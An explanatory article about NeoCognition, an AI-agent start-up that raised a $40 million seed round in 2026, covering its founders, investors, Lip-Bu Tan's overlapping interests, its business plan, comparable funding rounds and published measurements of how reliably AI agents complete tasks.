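# NeoCognition and its $40 million seed round for self-learning AI agents

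## The company, its founders and the April 2026 announcement

NeoCognition, a company in Palo Alto, California, researches AI agents, which are programs that carry out work on a computer with little supervision. Yu Su, Xiang Deng and Yu Gu, computer scientists who had worked together at Ohio State University, founded it in 2025. They want to build an agent that learns on the job, much as a new employee does, and in time becomes an expert in one workplace. The public first heard of the company on 21 April 2026, when it announced that it had raised $40 million from investors.

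These agents run on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to produce text, code and decisions. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are the numbers inside it. Current models have billions of them. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on an LLM.

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or office software. A chatbot can explain how to claim back a train fare, while an agent can open the firm's expense system, fill in the form, attach the receipt and submit it. An agent works in a loop. The model picks an action, the surrounding software executes it and returns the result, such as a new screen or an error message, and the model uses that result to pick the next action. One wrong click can spoil every step after it, which is one reason agents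 fail at tasks whose individual steps all look easy.

In most such systems, the weights stay fixed while the agent works. If the agent learns on Monday that this firm rejects claims without a project code, it loses that information by Tuesday unless someone has arranged to store it. NeoCognition's founders think this is what keeps agents from becoming dependable.

### The announcement

A start-up in "stealth" keeps its plans, and sometimes its existence, out of public view. It "emerges" when it first presents itself to the press, often timed to coincide with news of an investment. NeoCognition's investment was a seed round, a young company's first substantial sale of shares, or rights to shares, to investors. Seed investors often buy before the company has a product to sell, so they are betting mostly on the people and the idea.

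NeoCognition (2026) announced in a press release that Cambium Capital and Walden Catalyst Ventures had co-led its $40 million round. It described the round as oversubscribed, meaning that investors offered more money than the company accepted. The company's name had already appeared in public before it left stealth. Fast AI Jobs' *NeoCognition Software Engineer Jobs* (2026) lists three openings under that name in Palo Alto, posted on 9 April.

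The release describes agents that will keep learning the structure, workflows and constraints of the place where they operate, and that will specialize "by learning a world model of work". A world model is an internal model that predicts what each action would lead to in an environment, in this case an office and its software. According to NeoCognition, such agents become faster, cheaper to run and more reliable, and their better understanding of their surroundings also makes them safer where mistakes have serious consequences. Su added that current models need "extensive manual customization" before they are useful inside a particular firm, and that agents that learned the firm for themselves would remove that need.

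Nearly all of this is in the future tense. The research "will create" a new class of agents, and Landon Downs, managing partner at Cambium, spoke of "a novel learning mechanism that will allow agents to specialize very quickly". The release doesn't explain the mechanism or report a trial of it. That is normal for a seed-stage company, but it means the announcement is evidence of what the founders intend and what investors believe, not evidence that the method works.

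The Next Web's *NeoCognition raises $40M seed to build AI agents that specialise through experience* reported that the company plans to sell mainly to enterprises rather than consumers, especially to established vendors of software as a service (SaaS), which rent out software over the internet. These vendors could embed NeoCognition's system in their products to offer customers AI workers that improve with use, or add agents to existing features. Vista Equity Partners, one of the smaller participants in the round, owns many enterprise software companies and could introduce NeoCognition to potential customers.

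### The founders

Su is the chief executive and the best known of the three. *Yu Su*, a profile on the peer-review site OpenReview, lists undergraduate study at Tsinghua University in Beijing from 2008 to 2012, a doctorate at the University of California, Santa Barbara, from 2012 to 2018, and then a research post at Microsoft until 2024. At Microsoft, Su belonged to Semantic Machines, a conversational AI group. Su became a professor at Ohio State in January 2020, while still at Microsoft, and co-directs the university's natural language processing group. AI Engineer's *Yu Su* records a promotion to associate professor in 2025, along with a Sloan Research Fellowship, an American award for early-career researchers. Schmidt Sciences' *Yu Su* lists Su in that funder's AI Safety Science programme.

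Su says venture capitalists had pressed for a company for some time, and that he had resisted. The Next Web reported that he agreed after concluding that the underlying models had become good enough for agents that adapt to a particular user or workplace. The founders spun the company out of their university research in 2025. Some job-board listings give 2026 as the founding year, but that is the year of the launch. Gu's OpenReview entry, *Yu Gu*, lists the co-founder job as starting in 2025. Su remains a professor at Ohio State, and the group there still publishes under the university's name, which matters when working out what the company itself has produced.

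Deng earned a first degree at the University of Science and Technology of China, then a doctorate at Ohio State between 2018 and 2023, supervised by Huan Sun, a frequent co-author of Su's. Deng's curriculum vitae lists internships at Microsoft, Amazon and Google during the doctorate, a dissertation on using language models as a general interface to the web, and a place on the Ohio State team that came third in Amazon's first contest for task-assisting chatbots. In August 2023 Deng joined Google Labs as a research engineer, working on the coding ability of large models.

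Deng's later papers address problems close to those NeoCognition has taken on. The bibliography *Xiang Deng* lists three from 2025, on training software engineering agents with feedback from their environment, a guardrail for web agents, and a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) published the benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro*, through Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. It has 1,865 programming problems from 41 actively maintained code repositories, and some of the tasks would take a professional hours or days. The publication does not make clear whether Deng worked for Scale at the time.

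Gu came to the company straight from Ohio State, where Gu was a doctoral student from 2019 to 2025. Gu first worked on semantic parsing, which means translating a question in ordinary language into a formal query that a database can run, and moved towards language agents from 2022. The two subjects are related because in both a model has to produce something that a particular system, with its own tables and rules, will accept. In 2022, a paper by Gu and Su on answering questions from large knowledge bases won an Outstanding Paper Award at COLING, a computational linguistics conference.

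The three founders have published research together. Su's home page lists a 2023 paper, *Don't Generate, Discriminate*, written by Gu, Deng and Su alone. It proposes tying a language model to a real environment by having it judge candidate answers instead of writing one from scratch. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL, the field's main conference. AgentBench, an early test suite for language models acting as agents, has 22 authors, including all three founders.

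### The claims about earlier research

In its press release, the company bases much of its case on three projects that it calls "seminal and award-winning". Mind2Web, a 2023 dataset for building and testing agents that follow instructions on websites, contains more than 2,000 tasks across 137 real sites. SeeAct is a study of web agents that use both images of a page and its underlying code. MMMU is a benchmark of questions that combine text and images and require university-level knowledge.

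The release attributes these to "Su's team", which is fair if "team" means the university group. Mind2Web lists Deng first, Gu second and Su last, a position that usually marks the senior researcher in this field. Su is the only founder listed on SeeAct and MMMU, according to the author lists on Su's page. MMMU has 22 authors, and Su is one of three corresponding authors. Some of Su's co-authors on these two papers may have since joined NeoCognition's staff.

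In the same paragraph of the release, NeoCognition makes a larger claim, that the team's research is "widely used in every frontier large language model" built by the three leading American developers, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Frontier models are the most capable ones of their time. The release cites no document from any of the three developers to support the claim. NeoCognition makes a softer claim in its self-description in F4 Fund's *NeoCognition is the AI agent lab for specialized intelligence*, that the founding team's research "is used in frontier models" from those companies and others.

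Developers could have "used" the team's research in two senses. A developer that tests a finished model on MMMU and publishes the score has used the research, even if none of it went into building the model. A developer that trained a model on Mind2Web's recorded tasks would have used it in a stronger sense. The first kind of use is common for well-known benchmarks and would be enough to make a modest version of the claim plausible. It would show that the founders know how to measure agents, but the three projects offer only indirect support for the company's promise of a way for agents to learn.

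### What the company had disclosed at launch

At the time of the announcement, NeoCognition had roughly 15 employees, most of them with doctorates. The Next Web found no publicly available product and no technical account of the method beyond the phrase "world model". Su's argument starts from the claim that current agents complete tasks as intended only about half the time. The company had published no test results, either to support that figure or to show that its own agents do better. Walden Catalyst Ventures' *NeoCognition Emerges from Stealth to Build Expert AI Agents* repeats the figure without a source.

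NeoCognition's *Member of Technical Staff [Research]* job advertisement from the same month lists LLM reasoning, post-training and the design of agent systems as topics. Post-training is further training after a model's main training run, and it changes the model's weights. The design of agent systems concerns the software around the model, including any notes or memory it can consult. The company therefore seems to be working on both the model and the software around it, although an advertisement shows only what an employer wants to work on.

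NeoCognition's *Member of Technical Staff [Product]* was an opening for "one of the founding engineers", who would turn the research into applications, and into interfaces and code libraries that other firms' programmers could build on. The interfaces and libraries fit the plan to sell to software vendors. The phrase "founding engineers" suggests that product work had barely begun in April 2026.

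### From April to December 2026

*QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026), published in May, presents a family of open models that search the web over many steps and write up what they find with citations. Su is among the 19 authors but is listed under Ohio State, and the only other affiliation is an Amazon laboratory in San Francisco. The paper is easy to mistake for NeoCognition's first because it also appears on the company's page at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The page's activity feed shows papers that individual members have claimed as their own, and one of its two members had claimed *QUEST*.

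The paper's content does not closely match the company's programme either. *QUEST* models learn their skill in training, from about 8,000 synthetic tasks. During a long search, a second model condenses the history so far into notes under three headings (trusted, untrusted and uncertain), which the agent uses to continue that search. NeoCognition wants its agents to carry lessons from one task to the next, for months, inside a particular firm. Xie and colleagues released *QUEST*'s models, data and training scripts, whereas NeoCognition's Hugging Face page showed no public models or datasets in June. This is weak evidence about the company's progress, since a company that hopes to sell its system has little reason to give parts of it away.

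Su gave the fullest public account of the company's thinking that summer at the AI Engineer World's Fair, a conference for people who build AI software. The fair ran from 29 June to 2 July in San Francisco, and its organiser, AI Engineer (2026), listed 562 sessions on the printed schedule. Su told the audience at the start that the talk would be mainly conceptual, and it included no product, demonstration or test result. Su distinguished intelligence, the ability to reason through an unfamiliar problem, from expertise, which a person or a machine builds up in one setting. Su presented continual learning, meaning learning that goes on after training and carries over from task to task, as the link between the two.

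Near the end of the transcript of AI Engineer's *Intelligence + Continual Learning = Expertise* (2026), Su lists open questions that are its most useful part for an outsider judging how far the company has come. Su asks how to define and measure expertise at all, given that it probably differs from one environment to another. Su also asks how an agent can stay reliable while it keeps changing, and how to combine learning that alters the weights with learning stored elsewhere, since Su believes an agent needs both. A company selling agents that learn on the job would need at least working answers to all of these questions.

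Su also presented his most ambitious idea as a hypothetical. He asked what would happen if researchers could find a learning algorithm so good that, past a certain level of raw intelligence, expertise would keep growing without a stronger underlying model. Ten weeks earlier, Downs, an investor, had placed a novel learning mechanism "at the core of NeoCognition". The two statements are compatible, because the company may have a useful mechanism that falls well short of Su's ideal. But Su, the chief executive, treated the central problems as unsolved when he spoke to engineers.

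In late August, AI Engineer's company profile, *NeoCognition*, repeated the plan to sell to software firms but named no product or customer. Simplify's job-board profile, also titled *NeoCognition*, listed four open positions in May, August and early November. Simplify put the staff at 11 to 50 and noted that the company had disclosed no customers or revenue since its launch. By early December 2026, there was still no public sign of a product, a paper under the company's name or a paying customer.

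## The investors, the business plan and comparable funding rounds

In its press release, NeoCognition used its backers' names and praise to support its idea. The credibility of each endorsement depends on what the backer knows about the subject and stands to gain.

### The two lead investors

A lead investor negotiates the terms of a round and usually invests the most, while the other investors join on the same terms. NeoCognition's release names two lead investors but doesn't give the amount either invested.

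Cambium Capital, one of NeoCognition's investors, invests mainly in computing hardware. Venture Capital Archive, a directory of investment firms, lists it as a San Francisco firm founded in 2018 and led by Landon Downs. Its holdings include the AI chip companies Groq, SambaNova and Rivos and the quantum computing company IonQ. According to F4 Fund, Cambium looks for deep engineering in computing hardware or closely related software because it expects AI agents to need new kinds of machines. NeoCognition is a marginal fit because it makes software agents, and Cambium has a longer record of evaluating chips than learning methods.

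Both directories list Cambium's usual investment as $1 million to $5 million. If it kept to that range, the other investors supplied at least $35 million of the $40 million, but it may have invested well above its usual limit.

The other lead, Walden Catalyst Ventures, grew out of Walden International, a venture firm that Lip-Bu Tan founded. According to the encyclopedia article *Walden International*, Walden Catalyst launched in November 2021 with $550 million for young "deep tech" companies, whose products depend on difficult science or engineering. Half of NeoCognition's round would be less than 4% of that sum. Venture funds expect many of their investments to fail and a few to cover the losses, so a fund can sensibly back an idea it thinks will probably not work.

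Walden Catalyst Ventures said in its investment announcement that it expects the next stage of AI to come from specialization as well as scale, and that recent progress in general models has made specialization possible. It also expects businesses to need agents that build up expertise in complex work. These are reasons to want the product NeoCognition is trying to make, but the announcement gives little reason to expect this team to succeed, apart from the founders' research record and experience building systems. The firm's portfolio page, *Building specialized intelligence for the agentic AI era*, describes a "platform" in the present tense, although NeoCognition had no public product at its launch.

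The two lead investors already had companies in common. Tan was chairman of both Rivos and SambaNova, according to Reuters' *Intel pursued deals that boosted CEO Lip-Bu Tan's fortune, sources say* (2025), and Cambium's holdings include both. Their decisions to back NeoCognition are therefore not entirely independent.

### The other backers

Vista Equity Partners is a private equity firm, a kind of investor that mostly buys established companies. The Next Web described Vista's portfolio of enterprise software companies as one of the largest in private equity.

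NeoCognition lists its remaining named backers under one heading, "angel investors and founding advisors", so it is unclear which of these individuals invested. Angel investors put in their own money, while an advisor may receive shares in return for help without investing.

Apart from Tan, the individual investors are Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the data company Databricks, and the AI researchers Dawn Song, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Luke Zettlemoyer. These four are probably better able than most funds to judge a learning mechanism, so their public backing is some evidence for the company's approach. Only Stoica is quoted in the release, writing cautiously that the approach "has the potential to reach" the reliability that high-stakes work requires.

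Four smaller funds complete the list: A&E Investments, Salience Capital Partners, Nepenthe Capital and Frontiers Capital.

### Lip-Bu Tan's several roles

Tan appears twice in the release, as chief executive of Intel in the list of angels and advisers and as founding managing partner of Walden Catalyst in the endorsement he gives further down.

He may also be behind a third investor on the list. Intel's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026), sent to shareholders before the annual meeting, names a venture fund called A&E Investments LLC as an affiliate of Walden. Reuters also lists the almost identically named A&E Investment LLC among Tan's investment vehicles. The similar names don't prove that either is the A&E Investments that backed NeoCognition.

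Tan expressed confidence that NeoCognition is "uniquely positioned to tackle the hardest challenges in agentic AI". His firm owns part of the company, or a right to part of it, and gains if customers, recruits and later investors believe him. The investment is better evidence of his opinion than the quotation. The release names neither Intel nor its venture arm, Intel Capital, among the backers, though Tan's Intel title adds prestige and might lead a hurried reader to conclude that Intel had examined or funded the start-up.

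Journalists have often written about Tan's dual role as Intel's CEO and a venture investor, though not in connection with NeoCognition. King (2025), in *Intel CEO dogged by decades of China chip bets, board work*, reported that five months after joining Intel, Tan was still chairman of Walden International and founding managing partner of Walden Catalyst and Celesta Capital. A source told Reuters that Intel's board knew about these interests when it hired him and accepted them in the hope that he could revive the company.

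The Rivos case shows how such a position can pay. In the summer of 2025 Tan, then chairman of Rivos, proposed that Intel buy the company. Intel's board replied that he had a conflict of interest and no AI strategy to justify the purchase. Meta later made an offer, Intel followed with its own, and Meta then raised its bid. Some of Reuters' sources put the final package at around $4 billion, about twice the $2 billion valuation Rivos had sought earlier in the year. As a Rivos shareholder, Tan stood to gain from the bidding even though Intel lost.

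Intel requires Tan to stay out of investment decisions from which he might benefit. The protection has a weak point at Intel Capital, whose investment committee consists of Tan and the finance chief, David Zinsner. When Tan steps aside, the decision falls to Zinsner, who reports to him. Two corporate governance experts told Reuters that Tan should have sold his holdings, put them in a blind trust or had the board set up a special committee. One of them, Daniel Taylor of the Wharton School, added that Intel shouldn't have to pass up good investments because its chief executive is well connected. People familiar with Tan's thinking say he believes his roles on both sides let him negotiate deals that benefit everyone.

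Intel disclosed more in March 2026, when its proxy statement described investments in four unnamed companies linked to Tan. Dastin and Cherney of Reuters identified them as SambaNova, OPAQUE Systems, EPIC Microsystems and 3D Glass Solutions. Intel replied that it had owned shares in three of the four before Tan became chief executive, and that long-time investors in specialized industries are bound to overlap. Taylor saw nothing inherently wrong with the disclosure. In July, Reuters' *Intel providing chip technology to startup in rare deal* (2026) reported that Intel was giving some of its processor technology to RosaicLabs, a new company whose chief executive had long invested alongside Tan.

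China Money Network's *Intel's China Ties Drew Trump's Scrutiny as CHIPS Funds Were Held* (2026) describes a letter in which Tan promised to sell his Chinese investments and put the proceeds in a blind trust. That promise wouldn't cover a stake in a Californian start-up.

For NeoCognition, this matters most if Intel becomes a customer, an investor or a bidder. A purchase by Intel would be weaker evidence that the technology works than a purchase by an unconnected company, because Tan, Intel's chief executive, has an interest in NeoCognition. Intel's audit committee reviews transactions above $120,000 in which an executive has a material interest. Its policy pre-approves some smaller deals, including those of up to $1 million with a company in which the executive's only tie is a stake of less than 10%. That exemption might not apply if Tan also advises NeoCognition.

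### The terms of the round

NeoCognition didn't disclose how oversubscribed the round was. The term would apply whether investors offered $41 million or $200 million in total. Founders can also make oversubscription more likely by setting a modest target.

The release also refers to "$40M in committed seed capital". Committed capital is money that investors have agreed to provide. The company may already have it, or it may arrive in instalments, sometimes only when the company reaches agreed goals. NeoCognition hasn't published a payment schedule or any conditions.

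NeoCognition filed a Form D for $40 million with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, according to an Intelligence360 News item dated 1 June 2026 and carried by the job board Simplify. Companies file this short notice within 15 days of the first sale when they sell shares privately under Regulation D, which exempts them from the standard registration of a public offering. NeoCognition's filing reportedly contained no details of investors or valuation.

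A company can file the form before it has raised the whole round. Deep Cogito, a San Francisco start-up that develops language models, had sold $28.5 million of a planned $40 million when it first filed on 8 April 2026, according to Innolope's *Deep Cogito Inc. raised $28.5M*. Innolope's *Deep Cogito Inc* gives a total of $39,999,956 from an amended form filed on 24 April. That was about four months before the company announced its round. The Intelligence360 item about NeoCognition gives only one figure, so it doesn't show whether NeoCognition had received the whole $40 million or was still collecting it.

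NeoCognition's valuation is also unknown, as is the share of the company that investors bought. The two are linked:

valuation after the round = money raised ÷ share of the company sold

The $40 million round would value NeoCognition at $200 million if investors received 20% of the company, or $400 million if they received 10%. Scaled Cognition, another AI company, raised $100 million in June 2026 at a reported valuation of $750 million (Dina, 2026, *Scaled Cognition raises $100M led by Khosla*). If that valuation includes the new money, its investors bought about 13%, and the same share of NeoCognition would imply a value of $300 million. Seed investors also often buy a right to future shares, with the price set in a later round. If NeoCognition's investors did this, the company might not yet have a fixed valuation.

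### How long the money could last

A company's "runway" is how long its cash will last, calculated by dividing its cash by its yearly spending. NeoCognition hasn't published its costs, so the figures below rest on assumptions. The staff count of 15 is the approximate figure from the launch. The assumed costs are $10 million a year for computing and $600,000 a year per person, which covers salary, benefits and office costs for researchers whom large AI companies would also like to hire. The example ignores income and interest and treats the whole $40 million as available from the start.

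| Assumed staff and computing | Cost per year | How long $40 million lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 15 people, no computing costs | $9 million | 4.4 years |
| 15 people, $10 million of computing | $19 million | 2.1 years |
| 30 people, $10 million of computing | $28 million | 1.4 years |

The first row is unrealistic for an AI company, but it shows how much the computing bill matters. That bill would depend on how the agents learn, because repeatedly training a model's weights requires many rented processors, while an agent that keeps its lessons in written notes needs computing mainly to run. NeoCognition's job advertisements mention both kinds of work.

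On the middle row's assumptions, the money would last until about mid-2028. The company would need to start raising its next round well before then, and investors at that stage usually want to see customers or at least strong test results. Simplify's profile lists the "long runway" as one of the company's strengths. That is fair if the team stays small, but doubling the staff would cut the runway to about 17 months.

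### Selling through software vendors

NeoCognition plans to sell through software vendors. Suppose one vendor sells payroll software to 2,000 employers, each of which has set it up with its own approval steps, job categories and exceptions. The vendor adds a NeoCognition agent to the product to handle routine payroll work at each employer. If the method works, the agent at a hospital learns how that hospital pays night shifts, and the agent at a building firm learns how that firm pays subcontractors.

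This plan has clear advantages for a company of 15 people. With one contract, it could reach thousands of workplaces without a large sales force. The vendor already has permission to handle the customers' data, and its software keeps records of what users did, which an agent might learn from. Payroll software also offers a limited set of actions, so an agent has less to learn than it would on the open web.

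The same arrangement leaves NeoCognition dependent on the vendor, which keeps the relationship with the customer and can change suppliers. Contracts would also have to settle who owns what an agent has learned. The hospital will not want its pay rules to reach a competitor through the vendor's product, so what agents learn at each workplace may have to stay separate. That would protect customers but stop NeoCognition from pooling experience across them, one of the usual advantages of having many users.

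Vista could shorten the search for a first vendor, since an owner can arrange a meeting and encourage a trial. But it can't make an unreliable agent useful, and a software company's managers would face the consequences if an agent paid people the wrong amount.

Simplify describes a wider business that includes services in AI governance and in reorganizing companies. Neither appears in NeoCognition's release or in The Next Web's account of the plan, so selling agents through vendors remains the best-supported description of the business.

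### Comparable funding rounds in 2026

NeoCognition's $40 million is large for a seed round, about 12 times the $3.3 million that Simplify calls the "industry standard" without giving a date or source. Simplify also compares the round with the seed money of Netflix ($2 million), Instacart ($2.3 million) and Robinhood ($3 million). Those companies started years earlier and did not need to hire AI researchers, so the comparison makes NeoCognition look more unusual than it is.

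Yoodli, which uses AI to coach people in communication, is a closer comparison. According to a Tech in Asia item on Simplify's page, Yoodli was valued at more than $300 million after raising $40 million, the same amount as NeoCognition. Yoodli's round was a Series B, which is usually the second large round after the seed.

Other companies that promised more dependable or better-informed AI raised both more and less than NeoCognition. For example, Nous Research raised $90 million to bring the Hermes AI agent to businesses (Dina, 2026), while Uvi raised $7.5 million to give AI agents the company context they lack (Stanciuc, 2026).

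| Company | Date in 2026 | Amount | Backers and other terms | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeoCognition | 21 April | $40 million | Cambium Capital and Walden Catalyst co-led; valuation undisclosed | Agents that learn one workplace by working in it |
| Scaled Cognition | 25 June | $100 million | Khosla Ventures led; reported valuation of $750 million | AI for businesses that does not "hallucinate", or invent facts |
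| Deep Cogito | Filings in April, announcement about four months later | $43 million | Amended filing showed $39,999,956 sold | Language models trained through repeated self-improvement |
| Nous Research | 7 October | $90 million | Chief executive called the sum "modest" | Taking its existing agent, Hermes, to businesses |
| Uvi | 14 October | $7.5 million | CT Innovations and Cardumen led | A layer that feeds company knowledge to agents such as Claude and GPT |

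Noeri, with $110 million, and Marble Cognition, with $3.75 million, also raised money for related aims that year.

The amounts raised don't show which company has the better idea, because Nous Research already had an agent when it raised its $90 million, whereas NeoCognition was asking investors to pay for research. Dillon Rolnick, the chief executive of Nous Research, said that "somehow, $90 million is modest in modern fundraising". By that standard NeoCognition's round was small for the AI industry, though it was large for a seed round.

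Uvi is the closest to NeoCognition in purpose. Both want to fix agents' lack of knowledge about the company they work in. Uvi supplies that knowledge to agents that other firms have built, while NeoCognition wants the agent to acquire it through its own work. Uvi's approach needs no new learning mechanism, which may partly explain why it could start with less than a fifth of NeoCognition's funding.

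### Funding researchers before they have a product

The Next Web described NeoCognition as part of a wider pattern in 2026, in which investors recruited academics who specialize in agents and funded them before they had a product, based only on their research record.

There is a reasonable case for doing so. If continual learning needs a scientific advance, a company that has to ship a product within six months will probably build something else. Few people have spent years studying how agents fail, and large AI companies can hire them at salaries a university can't match. An early investor also gets a larger share for the same money than one who waits for proof. In the release, Stoica argues that general-purpose agents are becoming "table stakes", the minimum every competitor has, so expertise will distinguish one product from another.

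A research record is less useful for predicting whether a team can sell software. Funding a company before it has a product also removes an early check, because outsiders can't see whether the work is on course. Simplify's profile lists further risks, including that business buyers still prefer software that behaves the same way every time. An agent that keeps changing as it learns would be hard to sell to them.

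The most serious risk on Simplify's list is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could copy the research and push prices down. Simplify attributes this to unnamed critics, but the laboratories' products support it. OpenAI added memory to ChatGPT in 2024, and in April 2025 extended it to draw on a user's past conversations. In September 2025 Anthropic released a memory tool that lets its model Claude save files during one session and read them in a later one. The next month it added Skills, folders of instructions and scripts that Claude opens when a task requires them. In February 2026 OpenAI launched Frontier, a platform on which businesses can give agents shared company information and feedback on their work.

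All of these products were available before NeoCognition left stealth. None of the memory features changes the model's weights while the agent works, so they fall short of the full ambition Su describes. But a customer may not care whether the weights change if an agent with good notes stops making the same mistake on expense claims.

The laboratories can also see how their agents perform across a huge number of tasks, subject to their customers' privacy terms, and they control the weights of their own models. An outside company can adjust a closed model only as far as its owner's services allow. To go further, it has to use a model with public weights or train its own at much greater cost. If NeoCognition builds on a laboratory's model, it will pay a competitor for its most important component.

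Software vendors may still prefer an independent supplier. A payroll company that builds its product around OpenAI's agents gives money and business knowledge to a firm that might later offer its own payroll agents. If NeoCognition stores enough of what its agents learn outside the model weights, a vendor could also switch underlying models without losing that learning. Uvi's round suggests that in October 2026 some investors still thought Claude and GPT lacked information about the companies that use them. To fill that gap profitably, NeoCognition would have to show that its agents learn a workplace better than a general agent with good notes. It had published no such comparison by early December.

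## How reliable AI agents are

Su says agents complete only about half of their tasks as intended. If he is right, an employer who can't tell which tasks failed has to check them all, which may take as long as doing the work. NeoCognition hasn't backed the figure with a benchmark of its own, but The Next Web called it broadly consistent with widely reported results for coding agents. Su hasn't specified which agents, tasks or scoring standard he means. Depending on those choices, the best agents scored anywhere from 3% to more than 90% in tests from 2026.

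### Success rate and consistency

The simplest measure of an agent's reliability is its success rate, the share of attempts in which it completes the task as intended. An agent that tries 100 tasks once each and completes 50 has a success rate of 50%.

Two very different agents could earn that score. Suppose agent A always completes the same 50 of 100 tasks and fails the rest, while agent B has an even chance of completing each task. An employer could learn which tasks A can do and keep the rest for people, but couldn't safely hand any task to B. According to The Next Web, Su complains that every task is a gamble, which describes B.

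Researchers tell the two apart by repeating each task. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which agents handle customer service for a shop and an airline, introduced a measure called pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged across tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out a successful attempt. It is of little use in customer service, where a failed attempt can send a customer's refund to the wrong account.

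If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimates for that task are:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of four attempts and k is 2. The four attempts form six pairs. Both attempts succeed in three of those pairs, so pass^2 is 50%. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%. Over eight attempts, agent A would have a pass^8 of 50% and agent B 0.4%.

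Real agents fall between A and B. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that on the shop tasks in τ-bench, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time on a single attempt and 25% of the time on all eight attempts. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, it would have succeeded on all eight only about 2% of the time. GPT-4o could therefore do some tasks reliably, and its failures were concentrated in the others.

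In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of this experiment. Microsoft staff and interns did most of the work. The researchers wrote 507 tasks for five business settings: a shop, a travel firm, a car insurer, and the internal help desks of an online bank and a consultancy. In each task, a simulated user makes a request but gives some of the necessary facts only if the agent asks for them. The agent has to follow a written policy and change the right records. It fails the attempt if hidden checks of the database find a single wrong, missing or extra change. The researchers tested 18 models and ran each task 20 times.

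Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate, 66.5%, and completed 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 attempts, so it succeeded only about 36% of the time on the remaining tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, a model with public weights, had a success rate of 51.7%, very close to Su's half. It completed 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time. Like agent B, Qwen succeeded at most tasks only some of the time, while Opus 5 is closer to agent A.

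Many failed attempts in this experiment made valid changes to the records and ended normally, so an employer couldn't find the failures by looking for error messages or reading the agent's closing note.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) runs tasks repeatedly and separates those an agent completes every time from those it completes only sometimes. It then uses a paired statistical test to check whether a new setting moved tasks from one group to the other. The same method would suit an agent that learns. Its developer could run the same tasks 20 times in the agent's first week and again after three months, then count how many had become dependable and how many no longer were.

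### Compounding error

If each step of a task succeeds with probability p, and the task needs n steps to go right, then:

chance of completing the task = p^n

If each step succeeds 85% of the time, an agent completes a ten-step task about 20% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes a fifty-step task about 60% of the time. To complete that task 90% of the time, it would need a success rate of 99.8% per step.

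This calculation assumes that success or failure at one step doesn't change the chances at the next, and that any failed step ruins the task. Neither assumption is quite true of real agents. An agent that opens the wrong customer's file at step three will probably get the following steps wrong too, because they build on the same mistake. An agent that understands a particular program well tends to do all the steps in it well, so its failures are concentrated in other tasks.

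Agents can also notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent repairs a share r of its failed steps, the success rate of each step rises from p to p + (1 − p) × r. For an agent that completes 85% of steps correctly and repairs 80% of its errors, the effective rate is 97%, and the chance of completing ten steps rises from 20% to 74%. A modest ability to catch errors can improve reliability more than a large increase in the initial success rate of each step.

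Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, found that Operator, a web agent OpenAI released in early 2025, routinely rechecked a task's requirements and corrected search filters it had missed or set wrongly. This was slow. On the tasks it completed, Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as a person, and some difficult tasks lasted up to 44 minutes. Rechecking also doesn't help when a mistake can't be undone, such as a payment to the wrong supplier.

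### How the founders' group measured web agents

NeoCognition's founders spent several years measuring this problem at Ohio State. Their results are the nearest thing to published evidence behind Su's figure.

For *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to record the sequence of actions that completed each task. The tasks covered 31 subject areas, and the test data included websites and whole subject areas absent from the training data. The agent worked on saved copies of the pages and earned credit for matching the recorded actions. This made experiments easy to repeat, but the agent got no credit for taking a different, equally good route through a site.

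According to Su's lecture slides, *The Intelligence Feedback Loop*, the Mind2Web agent read a page's underlying code and chose its next action from a list of options. SeeAct added a screenshot of the page, and a later version used only the screenshot and clicked on positions on the screen, as a person does.

*GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) also reports tests of SeeAct on live websites, where the model completed about half of the tasks, but only when a person carried out the actions it described. The agent often described the right next step but couldn't reliably find the right button. This early figure from the founders' research therefore measures only the model's planning.

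By early 2025, some developers were reporting much better results. OpenAI and the makers of Browser Use, a freely available web agent, had announced success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, then the most popular test on live websites. Su and colleagues doubted the figures and built a harder test. One of those colleagues was Dawn Song, whom NeoCognition later listed among its angel investors and advisors.

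Xue and colleagues checked 650 of the original Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% no longer worked or had outdated recorded solutions, because the websites had changed within about two years. They combined tasks that still worked with rewritten and new ones to make Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They rated a task easy if a person needed up to five steps, medium for six to ten and hard for eleven or more. They tested six agents, starting each on the right website and telling it not to use Google. At least two people judged every attempt, and a third settled disagreements.

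The table below gives the success rates from the human judges, followed by those from the team's automatic grader, which scored the same attempts with each of two OpenAI models.

| Agent | Human judges | Automatic grader with GPT-4o | Automatic grader with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 39.8% | 30.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 34.7% | 27.0% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 40.1% | 26.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 35.8% | 24.0% |
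| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 59.7% | 47.3% |
| Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 58.3% |

Three of the newer agents did no better than SeeAct, which was more than a year old. Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 90% of the easy tasks and Operator 83%, but the average success rate across all six agents fell by about 32 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15 from medium to hard.

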